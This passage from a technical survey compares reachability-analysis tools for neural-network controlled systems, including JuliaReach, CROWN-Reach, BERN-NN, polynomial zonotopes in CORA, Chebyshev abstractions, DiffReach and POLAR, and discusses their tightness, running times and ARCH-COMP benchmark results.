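JuliaReach's success on the Tora benchmark is hard to explain if the tool completely drops the link between the control input and the state. Each control step lasts one time unit, during which a control input u changes x₄ by u and x₃ by u/2. The polynomial that Dutta and colleagues fitted to this controller has coefficients of −0.69 for x₃ and −2.1 for x₄. An uncertainty r in u that has no link to the state would therefore cause an uncertainty of at least 0.69·r/2 + 2.1·r, or about 2.4r, in the next control input. For its proof in the 2026 competition, JuliaReach splits the initial set into 240 boxes, and the fitted polynomial varies by ±0.05 across one box. At that growth rate, the enclosure of x₄ would be wider than the safe range [−2, 2] after five control steps, yet the proof covers all twenty. Either the controller reacts much less strongly along most of the trajectory,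 or the code keeps more of the link than the printed formulas do. JuliaReach's documentation lists the reconstruction of the plant's starting set as a replaceable option, so the behaviour may also depend on the version.

### Experiments

Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on six problems from the 2021 ARCH-COMP competition, all with ReLU controllers, on a quad-core laptop. They compared it with Sherlock, which fits a regression polynomial to the network.

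| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control inputs | Control steps | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 2 | 50 | 526 s | 93 s |
| Tora | 4 | 300 | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | 2 | 20 | stopped after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 6 | 20 | stopped after 169 s | 29 s |

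The unicycle has to reach a small target after ten seconds, and simulated trajectories enter it only at the last moment. From the whole initial set, JuliaReach's enclosure fitted the target in three state variables but extended slightly below the lower limit of −0.2 in the fourth, y. Splitting the initial set into 24 boxes, three along x and eight along the angle, made the proof succeed. JuliaReach analysed the boxes one after another, taking about four seconds for each. Sherlock needed no splitting but had to analyse the two network outputs separately. NNV ran out of memory.

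JuliaReach was clearly inefficient on Tora, where Sherlock was 68 times faster because JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse zonotope enclosures of the network. The scaling argument above suggests that the long control step also contributes, since any overapproximation of the control input acts on the plant for a full time unit.

Sherlock stopped early on two problems, the double pendulum and the airplane. Both have several control inputs, for which Sherlock uses an approximate analysis. Its enclosure for the double pendulum diverged after the first control step, and splitting each dimension into 30,000 pieces only delayed this to the seventh step. Its enclosure for the airplane diverged after ten steps.

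Sherlock requires a ReLU in the output layer as well, so Schilling and colleagues altered the controllers of the last four problems for this comparison. The altered controllers no longer satisfy the original specifications, so those four rows give running times and enclosures but no proof of any property. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in the competition. Analysing a problem can also mean showing that its specification is violated, as with the airplane controller in the 2026 edition, where a single trajectory is enough.

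### Settings of the plant solver

The plant solver has three main parameters. The absolute tolerance controls the adaptive time step, the order in time is the highest power of t in the Taylor model, and the order in space is the highest degree in the variables of the initial set. Because the two orders are separate, a solver with order 1 in space and order 3 in time keeps the product of an initial-set variable s and time t, which a single order of 1 would truncate.

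The documentation of JuliaReach gives defaults of 10⁻¹⁰ for the tolerance, 8 for the order in time and 2 for the order in space. When the solver cannot validate a time step, it tries again with a smaller tolerance. For the unicycle, Schilling and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ and order 10. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list much looser settings for the current version:

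| Benchmark | Tolerance | Order in time | Order in space | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 10⁻³ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tora, ReLU controller | 3·10⁻² | 3 | 1 | 240 |
| Unicycle | 10⁻¹ | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Single pendulum | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 1 | 72 |
| Attitude control | 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With order 1 in space, the state's polynomials are linear in the initial variables, so the conversion to a zonotope is exact. In the worked example, the plant solver moves the quadratic terms into the remainder before this conversion.

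The unicycle proof now succeeds with a tolerance fourteen orders of magnitude larger than in 2021 and with three fewer boxes. This is partly because the tool now checks the target at exactly t = 10 instead of over the last time segment, which makes the final set smaller. But if the plant solver's error had been the limiting factor in 2021, such a loose tolerance would have made the proof fail. The splitting has hardly changed, which suggests that the network enclosure and the interface are the main sources of error on this problem.

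## Linear bounds, Bernstein bounds and polynomial zonotopes for the network

JuliaReach's zonotope records how the control input depends on the state, but its conversion to a Taylor model discards most of that information. Other tools keep the information by enclosing the network between two linear functions, between two polynomials, or in a polynomial zonotope.

### Linear bounds

CROWN encloses each network output between two linear functions of the input, so that for every x in a box

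W₁x + b₁ ≤ κ(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier that grew out of this method. The verifier accepts any function built from elementary operations, not only feed-forward networks.

CROWN encloses each activation function between two lines on the neuron's input interval, then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the replacement leads back to the network's input. Another pass with the two lines swapped gives the lower bound. A linear function over a box has its extremes at corners, so the numerical bounds are easy to compute. CROWN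 finds the neurons' input intervals at each layer with the same backward passes, so the work grows quadratically with the number of layers, as it does for symbolic remainders.

The two-layer tanh network from the section on layer-by-layer propagation shows why the direction matters. Its first output is u₁ = tanh(y₁ + y₂), with y₁ = tanh(0.5 + x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = tanh(x₁ + x₂), and both inputs lie within ±0.11. With parallel lines for each neuron, the enclosures are

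y₁ ∈ 0.4535 + 0.7818(x₁ − x₂) ± 0.0086

y₂ ∈ 0.9880(x₁ + x₂) ± 0.0009

u₁ ∈ 0.0473 + 0.8131(y₁ + y₂) ± 0.0088.

Substituting backwards gives

u₁ ∈ 0.4161 + 1.4390x₁ + 0.1676x₂ ± 0.0165.

The coefficient of x₂ is 0.8131 · (0.9880 − 0.7818), so its two contributions nearly cancel before the method computes any bounds. A method that encloses the error in a box after the first layer would add their magnitudes. Each input xᵢ is 0.1sᵢ plus an error of ±0.01, and including that error gives a first-order Taylor model in s₁ and s₂ with remainder ±0.0325.

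| Method | Remainder of u₁ | Half-width of the range of u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ zonotope | ±0.0847 | 0.2061 |
| Taylor models of order 2 | ±0.0510 | 0.2137 |
| Order 2 with symbolic remainders | ±0.0382 | 0.2009 |
| Linear bounds with parallel lines | ±0.0325 | 0.1932 |
| Exact | none | 0.1749 |

The linear bounds do better than the quadratic Taylor models here because most of the remainder comes from passing earlier errors through the layers, not from curvature. With parallel bounding lines, the backward pass gives the same result as a zonotope that uses the same bands. The improvement over DeepZ comes entirely from the slopes. For the first neuron, DeepZ uses a slope of 0.62, while the chord has a slope of 0.78.

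Parallel lines form a Taylor model directly, since the slope gives the polynomial and the gap gives the remainder. For lines with different slopes, a tool can use their average as the polynomial and half the largest gap on the box as the remainder. Forcing the lines to be parallel can loosen the bounds, especially for ReLU. On [−6, 10], the parallel band around ReLU has area 60, while the region between the chord and the line z has area 48.

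### CROWN-Reach and its interface

CROWN-Reach symbolically combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models from Flow\* to form the reachable set of the whole loop. Sasaki and colleagues describe four components: bound propagation for the controller, Taylor models for the plant, branch and bound, and a falsifier that samples trajectories. The tool can also use α-CROWN, a variant that optimises the slopes of the lines.

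When the enclosure is too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the input set and analyses the pieces in parallel. For smooth activation functions, the gap between the bounding lines shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving every side of the box cuts the network's error to about a quarter. The bound propagation can run on a GPU, but Flow\* runs on the CPU, and each piece needs its own flowpipes.

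Shen and Chou object that earlier combinations, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN. This seems to conflict with the description by Sasaki and colleagues, but both can be right. CROWN needs a box as its input domain, but a tool can, like ReachNN, use the state's interval hull only as that domain and then substitute the Taylor model into the linear bounds. The bounds must then hold even in corners of the hull that contain no reachable states. The algorithm paper for CROWN-Reach has not yet appeared, so the description in the competition report is the best guide to its interface.

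The corners can make the error much larger. For example, on the thin diagonal strip x₁ = s₁ + 0.1s₂, x₂ = s₁ − 0.1s₂, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has input 0.2s₂. This stays within ±0.2, so the parallel band has an error of ±0.05. On the hull, x₁ and x₂ vary independently within ±1.1, so the input ranges over ±2.2 and the error is ±0.55.

Shen and Chou avoid the hull by making the Taylor model part of the network. If the state is c + Az + r, with z in the unit box and r in the remainder, they run CROWN on κ(c + Az + r) with z and r as inputs. CROWN handles the added first layer exactly because it is linear. They require CROWN's lower and upper lines to be parallel, so the output is again a linear Taylor model in z. Its remainder consists of the gap between the lines and the range of the terms in r.

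Their printed proof gives the upper and lower lines the same offset, so it includes only the terms in r. Taken literally, the proof would leave the network's approximation error out of the enclosure. Their earlier conversion between linear bounds and Taylor models uses two offsets, so the slip is probably in the proof and not in the method.

### A differentiable version

At the start of each control step, Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach uses CROWN to turn the state's Taylor model into a linear Taylor model of the control input. It then uses Picard iteration to compute flowpipes over several short segments with the control input held constant. Both computations run in one program on a graphics processor, and the program can also differentiate the size of the reachable set with respect to the network's weights. The plant's equations can themselves be a neural network.

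Shen and Chou use the derivatives in training. They add a penalty to the usual training loss, equal to the logarithm of one plus the summed widths of the reachable sets. Networks trained this way track and predict only slightly worse than ordinary ones, and their reachable sets are much tighter. To keep training stable, Shen and Chou gradually lengthen the horizon and shrink the initial uncertainty.

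On a quadrotor with known equations, DiffReach took about as long as immrax, an interval-based tool that also runs on graphics processors, but up to 95 per cent of immrax's reachable sets had infinite volume because of numerical overflow. In a discrete-time test with a neural-network plant, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as running CROWN over all the steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser.

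The largest system was a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the reachable sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table gives the width of the set that contains the arm's tip.

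| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Simulations underestimate the true set, so the real overestimation is smaller than these numbers. Splitting into 512 pieces removes about 29 per cent of the gap between the enclosure and the simulations horizontally and 54 per cent vertically.

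Long horizons are a bigger problem. For a neural controller on the quadrotor, the median volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Those medians exclude the 42 per cent of trajectories whose sets became infinite. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight pieces lowered the ratio over the longer horizon to 6.2 and the share of trajectories with infinite sets to 24 per cent. Shen and Chou did not compare DiffReach with POLAR-Express or CROWN-Reach, so the experiments are better evidence of its speed than of its tightness.

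### Bernstein bounds through the layers

BERN-NN encloses each neuron between two polynomials instead of two lines. It relies on the range-enclosing property, which says that a polynomial in Bernstein form stays between its smallest and largest coefficients on its domain. This holds because every value of the polynomial there is an average of the coefficients, weighted by binomial probabilities.

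The polynomial x − x² has the exact range [−2, 1/4] on [−1, 1]. Its Bernstein coefficients at degree 2 are −2, 1 and 0, which give the enclosure [−2, 1], the same as interval arithmetic. At degree 4 the coefficients are −2, −0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0, so the upper bound falls to 0.5. The coefficients approach the graph of the polynomial as the degree rises, and the first and last always equal its values at the endpoints.

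For each neuron, Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Combine the polynomials of the previous layer. The upper polynomial of the weighted input uses the upper polynomials of neurons with positive weights and the lower polynomials of the others, and the lower polynomial does the reverse.
2. Read the neuron's input interval from the smallest coefficient of the lower polynomial and the largest coefficient of the upper one.
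3. Enclose ReLU on this interval between its Bernstein polynomial p and the shifted polynomial p − p(0).
4. Substitute the upper input polynomial into p and the lower one into p − p(0).

The gap between the resulting polynomials can vary with the input, whereas a Taylor model's remainder has the same width everywhere. However, the errors do not cancel between layers. If two neurons share an error and a later neuron subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, the first step of the algorithm adds the two errors, as interval arithmetic would.

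All the operations are arithmetic on arrays of coefficients, which suits graphics processors. To multiply two Bernstein polynomials, BERN-NN multiplies each coefficient by its binomial factor, multiplies the results like ordinary polynomials, and divides by the binomial factors of the new degree. For example, the product of two degree-1 polynomials with coefficients (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) has coefficients (a₀b₀, (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)/2, a₁b₁). To add polynomials of different degrees, BERN-NN first rewrites the lower-degree polynomial in the Bernstein basis of the higher degree.

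The size of the coefficient arrays limits BERN-NN. With order-2 ReLU polynomials, the degree doubles in every hidden layer, so three hidden layers give degree 8 in each input. A polynomial in six inputs then has 9⁶ = 531,441 coefficients, and each neuron has two polynomials. BERN-NN can reduce the polynomials to linear ones every few layers, which saves memory but reduces accuracy.

In tests on random networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the running time grew slowly up to about seven inputs and quickly after that. It grew almost linearly with the number of layers, and networks with over 1,000 neurons took less than two minutes. These scaling tests used weights drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, and trained controllers may behave differently. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues measure tightness by the average gap between the upper and lower polynomials, which is the relevant quantity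 if the plant computation uses the polynomials. They report bounds about half as wide as α-CROWN's on actual controllers.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope has two kinds of generators. The dependent ones are multiplied by products of powers of shared factors α₁, …, αₚ, and the independent ones each have a factor of their own. All factors range over [−1, 1]. For example, the state from the previous section,

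x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁²

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂²,

is a polynomial zonotope with four dependent generators. Any Taylor model on a box becomes a polynomial zonotope if each remainder turns into an independent generator. Sums, products and linear maps of polynomial zonotopes are exact, so the quadratic terms survive the step from the plant to the network. JuliaReach has to replace them with free symbols.

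Only the activation functions need an enclosure. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling, Althoff and Bak replace each one with a quadratic polynomial and an error interval. The MATLAB reachability toolbox CORA implements this approach.

The neuron u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) from the previous section shows the gain. Bounding each term of its input separately gives the interval [−0.5, 3.5]. The best linear band on this interval has an error of ±0.219. The best quadratic is

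ReLU(z) ∈ 0.0988z² + 0.6543z + 0.1512 ± 0.1512.

A tool may use any other quadratic, since the sampling bound for a single activation function certifies whichever one it picks. With the plant x₂′ = −u and a control step of 0.5, the widths of x₂ after the step are:

| Enclosure of the control input | Width of x₂ |
|---|---|
| Zonotope with matched generators | 2.43 |
| Polynomial zonotope, linear band | 1.68 |
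| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic | 1.47 |
| Exact | 1.37 |

Keeping the quadratic terms of the state helps more here than enclosing the neuron more tightly. The remaining slack comes from bounding the input range term by term, which is too loose to show that the neuron is always active. A sharper bound on that range would make the result exact.

The quadratic doubles the polynomial's degree, so here u has degree 4 in s₁ and s₂. Several layers would produce too many generators, so the tool has to reduce the order by merging small generators into independent ones. Using quadratics in every neuron therefore takes a lot of computation. Sasaki and colleagues note that CORA can refine the neuron enclosures automatically, so it does not have to start with the tightest enclosure everywhere.

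### Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor expansions

In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) keep the polynomial zonotopes and change only the polynomial that replaces each nonlinear function. Chebyshev interpolation matches a function at N + 1 points across the interval, spaced more closely near its ends, which keeps the largest error close to the best possible for degree N.

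As with tanh, the Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularities, the complex points where the function becomes infinite. For the sigmoid these are ±iπ, so the series fails on intervals with a half-width above π. Chebyshev interpolation needs only an ellipse around the interval that excludes them, and a thin enough ellipse always exists. If the singularities lie at distance d directly above and below the centre of an interval with half-width w, the error falls per degree by a factor of about

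ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], ρ is 2.06, so each extra degree halves the error. Xie and Alanwar measured the following largest errors:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8·10⁻¹¹ |

They prove that for functions with such singularities, no Taylor degree certifies a small tolerance on an interval with half-width above d, while Chebyshev interpolation can certify any width if the degree is high enough. The effect is strongest for steep sigmoid gates, which blend two control laws. A gate ten times as steep has its singularities ten times as close to the real axis, and the limit on the half-width is tightest at the switching point.

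The certified remainder is the smallest of several valid bounds. One comes from Lagrange's formula at the Chebyshev points and is 2ᴺ times smaller than the bound the same formula gives for a Taylor expansion.

The advantage is much smaller in a closed loop. The table shows how much wider the initial set can be with Chebyshev than with Taylor at degree 4 before the computation fails.

| System | Nonlinearity | Ratio |
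|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomial | 1.000 |
| Planetary orbit | power of the distance | 1.02 |
| Adaptive cruise control | tanh network | 1.05 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Oscillator with gated damping | sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Tora | sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |

On the benchmarks tested, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agree to eight significant digits at the published initial sets. On Tora with the sigmoid controller, they differ only when the initial set is dozens of times wider than published. The Taylor version fails at about 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version at about 102 times. This is consistent with POLAR's quadrotor experiments, where few neurons needed a Bernstein polynomial.

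Another cause of the small ratios is that Xie and Alanwar store the remainders in a box, and the wrapping effect ends both computations at about the same point once the box is around 1 wide. In their earlier runs the ratios were 1.33 to 1.38, but they fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter remainder bounds. Splitting the initial set also closes the gap, but takes 1.4 to 3 times as many runs. With a ReLU controller the ratio was exactly 1.

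Still, a small margin can decide whether a property is proved. On the two damped oscillators, with an initial set between the two limits, the Taylor version lost its enclosure after about 20 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the property. These proofs apply to a discrete-time version of each plant, in which a Runge–Kutta formula computes each step. Covering the continuous motion would require a bound on the formula's error and an enclosure of the states between steps.

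### Do polynomial zonotopes track dependencies?

Wang and colleagues give polynomial zonotopes the range-enclosure label with respect to the link from each state back to its initial state and time, while Xie and Alanwar emphasize the links between state coordinates, which the shared factors carry. Both descriptions are correct.

In the scalar loop from the first section, the state after one step is

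x₁ ∈ 0.268941 + 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911],

where the initial state is 0.5 + s. Replacing s with −s gives the same set of states, so as a polynomial zonotope nothing has changed. It is no longer a Taylor model of the flowmap, however. For the initial state 0.6, where s = 0.1, it gives values between 0.2083 and 0.2102, while the true state is 0.3315.

The next control step is exactly as tight as before, with a width of 0.0682. The network enclosure expresses the control input in the same variable as the state, so the controller's correction still cancels part of the state's variation. A tight loop only requires the state and the control input to share variables. Tracing an unsafe flowpipe back to the initial states that cause it also requires knowing which initial state each value of the variables represents.

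Polynomial zonotopes can provide that too, as long as the factors still describe the initial set. They do at the start and after exact operations. Order reduction loses part of this description when it merges dependent generators into independent ones, and a tool loses all of it when it boxes the set and introduces new factors. POLAR's soundness theorem covers each initial state separately, while the theorem of Xie and Alanwar guarantees only that one set contains another. By the criterion of Wang and colleagues, a Taylor model tool that replaces its state with a box in new variables also becomes a range method from that step on, unless it stores how the new variables depend on the old ones.

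## How tight and how fast the methods are

A valid enclosure can still be too loose to be useful, so a comparison of tools has to weigh tightness, meaning how closely an enclosure fits the true reachable set, against computation time. Nobody knows the true set for a realistic plant, so researchers measure tightness indirectly, and different measures can rank the same tools differently.

### Measures of tightness

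The width of the final set is the most direct measure of tightness, but it means little without the exact width. A width of 0.0682 in the scalar loop is good only because the exact width is 0.0650. The width also depends on which variable and time are chosen. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but its specification concerns only the altitude. An obstacle-avoidance property may depend on a set in the middle of the run, before a stable controller has pulled the trajectories together.

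The remainder width shows how much error a Taylor model has accumulated, so it is useful for comparing variants of one tool, as in POLAR's ablation. It is a poor measure for comparing different representations. In the two-layer tanh network, for example, the order-2 Taylor model had a smaller remainder than the DeepZ zonotope but a wider output range.

A third measure is the distance from the enclosure to simulated trajectories. Simulated states lie inside the true reachable set, so this distance exaggerates the overestimation, especially in high dimensions. With six uncertain variables, a uniformly random initial state has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the tenth of every variable's range nearest a given corner. If the extreme trajectory starts there, 100,000 simulations will probably miss it.

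The share of properties a tool proves, which users care about most, depends on the margins in the specifications. If the unsafe region begins just outside one tool's enclosure and just inside another's, the tools get different verdicts from nearly equal sets. The word "verified" can also cover different guarantees. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition entry GoTube, whose enclosures hold only up to a chosen statistical confidence.

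Running times can be meaningfully compared only at similar tightness. A loose enclosure can even make a tool slower, because the flowpipes of later steps start from a larger set.

### POLAR against the tools of 2022

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on 28 cases: six small plants with four controllers each, adaptive cruise control, a quadrotor that follows a planner, attitude control, and the 12-state quadrotor. All tools ran on the same six-core machine. POLAR, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 used a single core, and ReachNN\* also used a graphics processor. POLAR succeeded on all 28 cases, ReachNN\* on 20 of the 25 it could accept, Verisig 2.0 on 13 of 16, and Sherlock on all six ReLU cases. NNV proved none of the properties, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its design for linear plants.

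The table gives times in seconds for some of the cases. A dash means that the tool does not accept the controller.

| Case | POLAR | ReachNN\* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, ReLU | 13 | 29 | 42 | – |
| Plant 2, tanh | 3 | 75 | – | unknown |
| Plant 5, tanh | 31 | unknown | – | 265 |
| Plant 6, ReLU and tanh | 20 | 1,413 | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 312 | unknown | – | 5,045 |
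| Quadrotor with planner | 61 | – | – | 1,065 |
| Attitude control | 194 | – | – | unknown |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 1,271 | – | – | unknown |

Huang and colleagues report that POLAR was on average 8 times and at most 71 times faster than the next-fastest tool. The factor of 71 comes from plant 6 with the mixed controller, where the only competitor, ReachNN\*, ran out of memory and was timed on a different machine with 128 GB. The median speedup over the cases with a successful competitor is about 3.6. That is still a clear advantage, but a parallel Verisig 2.0 would remove much of it on some problems. In a later test with several threads, Verisig 2.0 needed 1,980 seconds for adaptive cruise control instead of 5,045.

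In the two hardest cases, the tools differed in ways that more cores would not fix. On attitude control, which has six state variables, three control inputs and 30 control steps, POLAR's flowpipes stayed close to the simulated trajectories throughout. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps because its remainders exploded. NNV reached step 25 by splitting the state space heavily, then ran out of memory.

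For the quadrotor, POLAR computed all 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps and failed at the fourth. NNV ran out of memory during the first step. These results come from POLAR's developers, who chose the settings for every tool. All the tools have since changed or been superseded.

### POLAR-Express against six tools

A year later, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with Verisig 2.0, NNV, JuliaReach, CORA, RINO (which encloses plant motion by series in time with interval coefficients), and a baseline that passes output ranges from α,β-CROWN to Flow\*. They tuned each tool to produce similar enclosures, though they give no numerical criterion for "similar", and compared the running times. When a tool could not prove a property, they report the result from the best settings they found.

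The table covers 29 cases. A definite verdict is a proof that the property holds or that it fails. The last four columns give times in seconds, and "U" means the enclosure was too loose for a verdict.

| Tool | Cases attempted | Definite verdicts | Cruise control | Docking | Attitude control | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express, 12 threads | 29 | 29 | 2.8 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 529 |
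| CORA | 28 | 25 | 3.7 | 33.5 | 1.9 | U, 2,219 |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | U, 29.9 | 37.3 | 19.9 | U after 25 steps |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 | 1,980 | U, 3,331 | U, 1,272 | U after 1 step |
| RINO | 17 | 12 | 10.1 | crashed | 121 | crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | 29 | 2 | U, 1,806 | U, 3,120 | U, 583 | U after 3 steps |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | U, 39.6 | U, 74.0 | U, 358 | U after 1 step |

POLAR-Express was the only tool that reached a verdict in every case, but CORA was faster on docking and attitude control, and RINO was faster on some of the small plants. On the quadrotor whose network picks actions from a finite list, Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds, 73 times as long as POLAR-Express, and the α,β-CROWN baseline ended without a verdict after 10,854 seconds.

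Wang and colleagues report soundness problems with CORA. Its reachable sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories. On benchmark 5, its simulations differed from those of the other tools, which suggests that CORA was analysing a different system, perhaps because the benchmark was translated incorrectly. Three of CORA's 25 verdicts come from benchmark 5.

JuliaReach took 16 to 21 seconds on nearly all the small cases, regardless of the plant or network. Wang and colleagues traced most of this time to memory allocation. They also timed the first run of each analysis, whereas JuliaReach by default reports a second run after a warm-up. Julia compiles code when a program first calls it, so their times probably include compilation.

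Published times for the same method can differ more than times for different methods. For controllers without ReLU, single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR, and both papers describe the same processor and memory. Yet adaptive cruise control took 312 seconds in the POLAR paper and 4.5 seconds in the POLAR-Express paper, probably because the settings or the task differed.

The verdicts need similar care, because the 2023 table has disproofs for four of the cases listed as successes in the 2022 table. The 2022 table probably gives a time for any definite answer, whether proof or disproof, although according to its caption a time means that the property was verified.

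### The neural-network category of ARCH-COMP

The annual ARCH competition has had a category for neural-network controlled systems since 2019. POLAR took part in the 2022 edition alongside CORA, JuliaReach and NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). Each team ran its tool on its own machine, so the run times depend partly on the hardware. Since 2023 the organisers have run every entry on a common server.

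CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in the 2026 competition. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. POLAR and Verisig did not take part either, so there is no like-for-like ranking of them against the current tools. Sasaki and colleagues state that the competition does not aim to rank tools, and that the choice of benchmarks may favor some tools over others.

The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest has 12 inputs. The following tasks separate the tools best:

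- Adaptive cruise control: keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes.
- Tora: stay in the box [−2, 2]⁴ with the ReLU controller, or reach a target with two smaller controllers.
- Double pendulum: keep two linked, actuated pendulums within given limits on angles and speeds.
- Attitude control: avoid an unsafe set of angular velocities and orientations.
- Quadrotor: start within 0.4 of zero in position and velocity and reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06.
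- Docking: approach another spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that depends on the distance.
- CartPole: balance a pole on a cart and bring the position, the angle and the angular velocity within ±0.001 of zero.
- Navigation: steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One controller had ordinary training, and the other's training used sets of states instead of single points so that it would be easier to verify.

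The verdicts and times in seconds are as follows. A dash means that the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | yes, 3.2 | yes, 2.9 | yes, 0.12 | yes, 0.49 |
| Tora, ReLU | 4 | 20 | yes, 9.0 | yes, 2.9 | – | yes, 65.6 |
| Tora, sigmoid | 4 | 10 | yes, 4.7 | yes, 7.1 | yes, 0.04 | yes, 0.15 |
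| Tora, ReLU and tanh | 4 | 10 | yes, 2.4 | yes, 5.9 | yes, 0.04 | yes, 0.12 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | yes, 5.2 | yes, 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | yes, 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unknown, 5.6 | yes, 67.3 | – | yes, 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | yes, 33.4 | yes, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | yes, 412 | yes, 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | yes, 2.3 | yes, 22.5 | yes, 32.6 | yes, 7.6 |
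| Docking | 4 | 40 | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | smaller set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

Some tools proved a benchmark property only for a smaller initial set than the benchmark specifies. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only for initial values within 0.004 of zero, a hundredth of the required range. CORA proved the CartPole property only after cutting each side of the initial set to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume. CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry is listed in the results as "Balancing".

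immrax cannot model a control input that stays constant between readings, so it assumes that the network responds continuously. Its short times therefore concern a different system. The distinction changes a verdict on the single pendulum benchmark. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property with sampled control, but with continuous feedback a trajectory from a corner of the initial set violates it. For attitude control, immrax's results table marks the property as falsified, while the text says that the tool verified it.

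The server's published specification lists a 64-core processor and no graphics processor, so CROWN-Reach's network bounds might be faster on other hardware.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Sasaki and colleagues found the verdicts of the four returning tools essentially unchanged from 2025. The main difference was that JuliaReach ran faster, because its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries to suit a new version of the Julia compiler rather than tightened its enclosures. The time for the Tora proof with the ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and the time for the double pendulum proof fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

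In Wang and colleagues' tests, JuliaReach failed on the adaptive cruise control problem and CORA failed on the quadrotor. The tools have changed a good deal since then, and in 2026 both proved the corresponding competition benchmarks.

Times from the two tables are not reliably comparable, even for the same problem. The competition's Tora task with the sigmoid controller has the same initial set, target and horizon as Wang and colleagues' benchmark 6. POLAR-Express took 0.52 seconds in 2023, and JuliaReach took 0.15 in 2026. But JuliaReach had taken 19.5 seconds in the 2023 test, so its own two times differ far more than the two tools' times do. The quadrotor times, 529 seconds for POLAR-Express on six cores and 33 for CORA on the server, are hard to compare for the same reason. CORA's result does show that polynomial zonotopes can now handle a problem that only POLAR could solve in the earlier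 tests.

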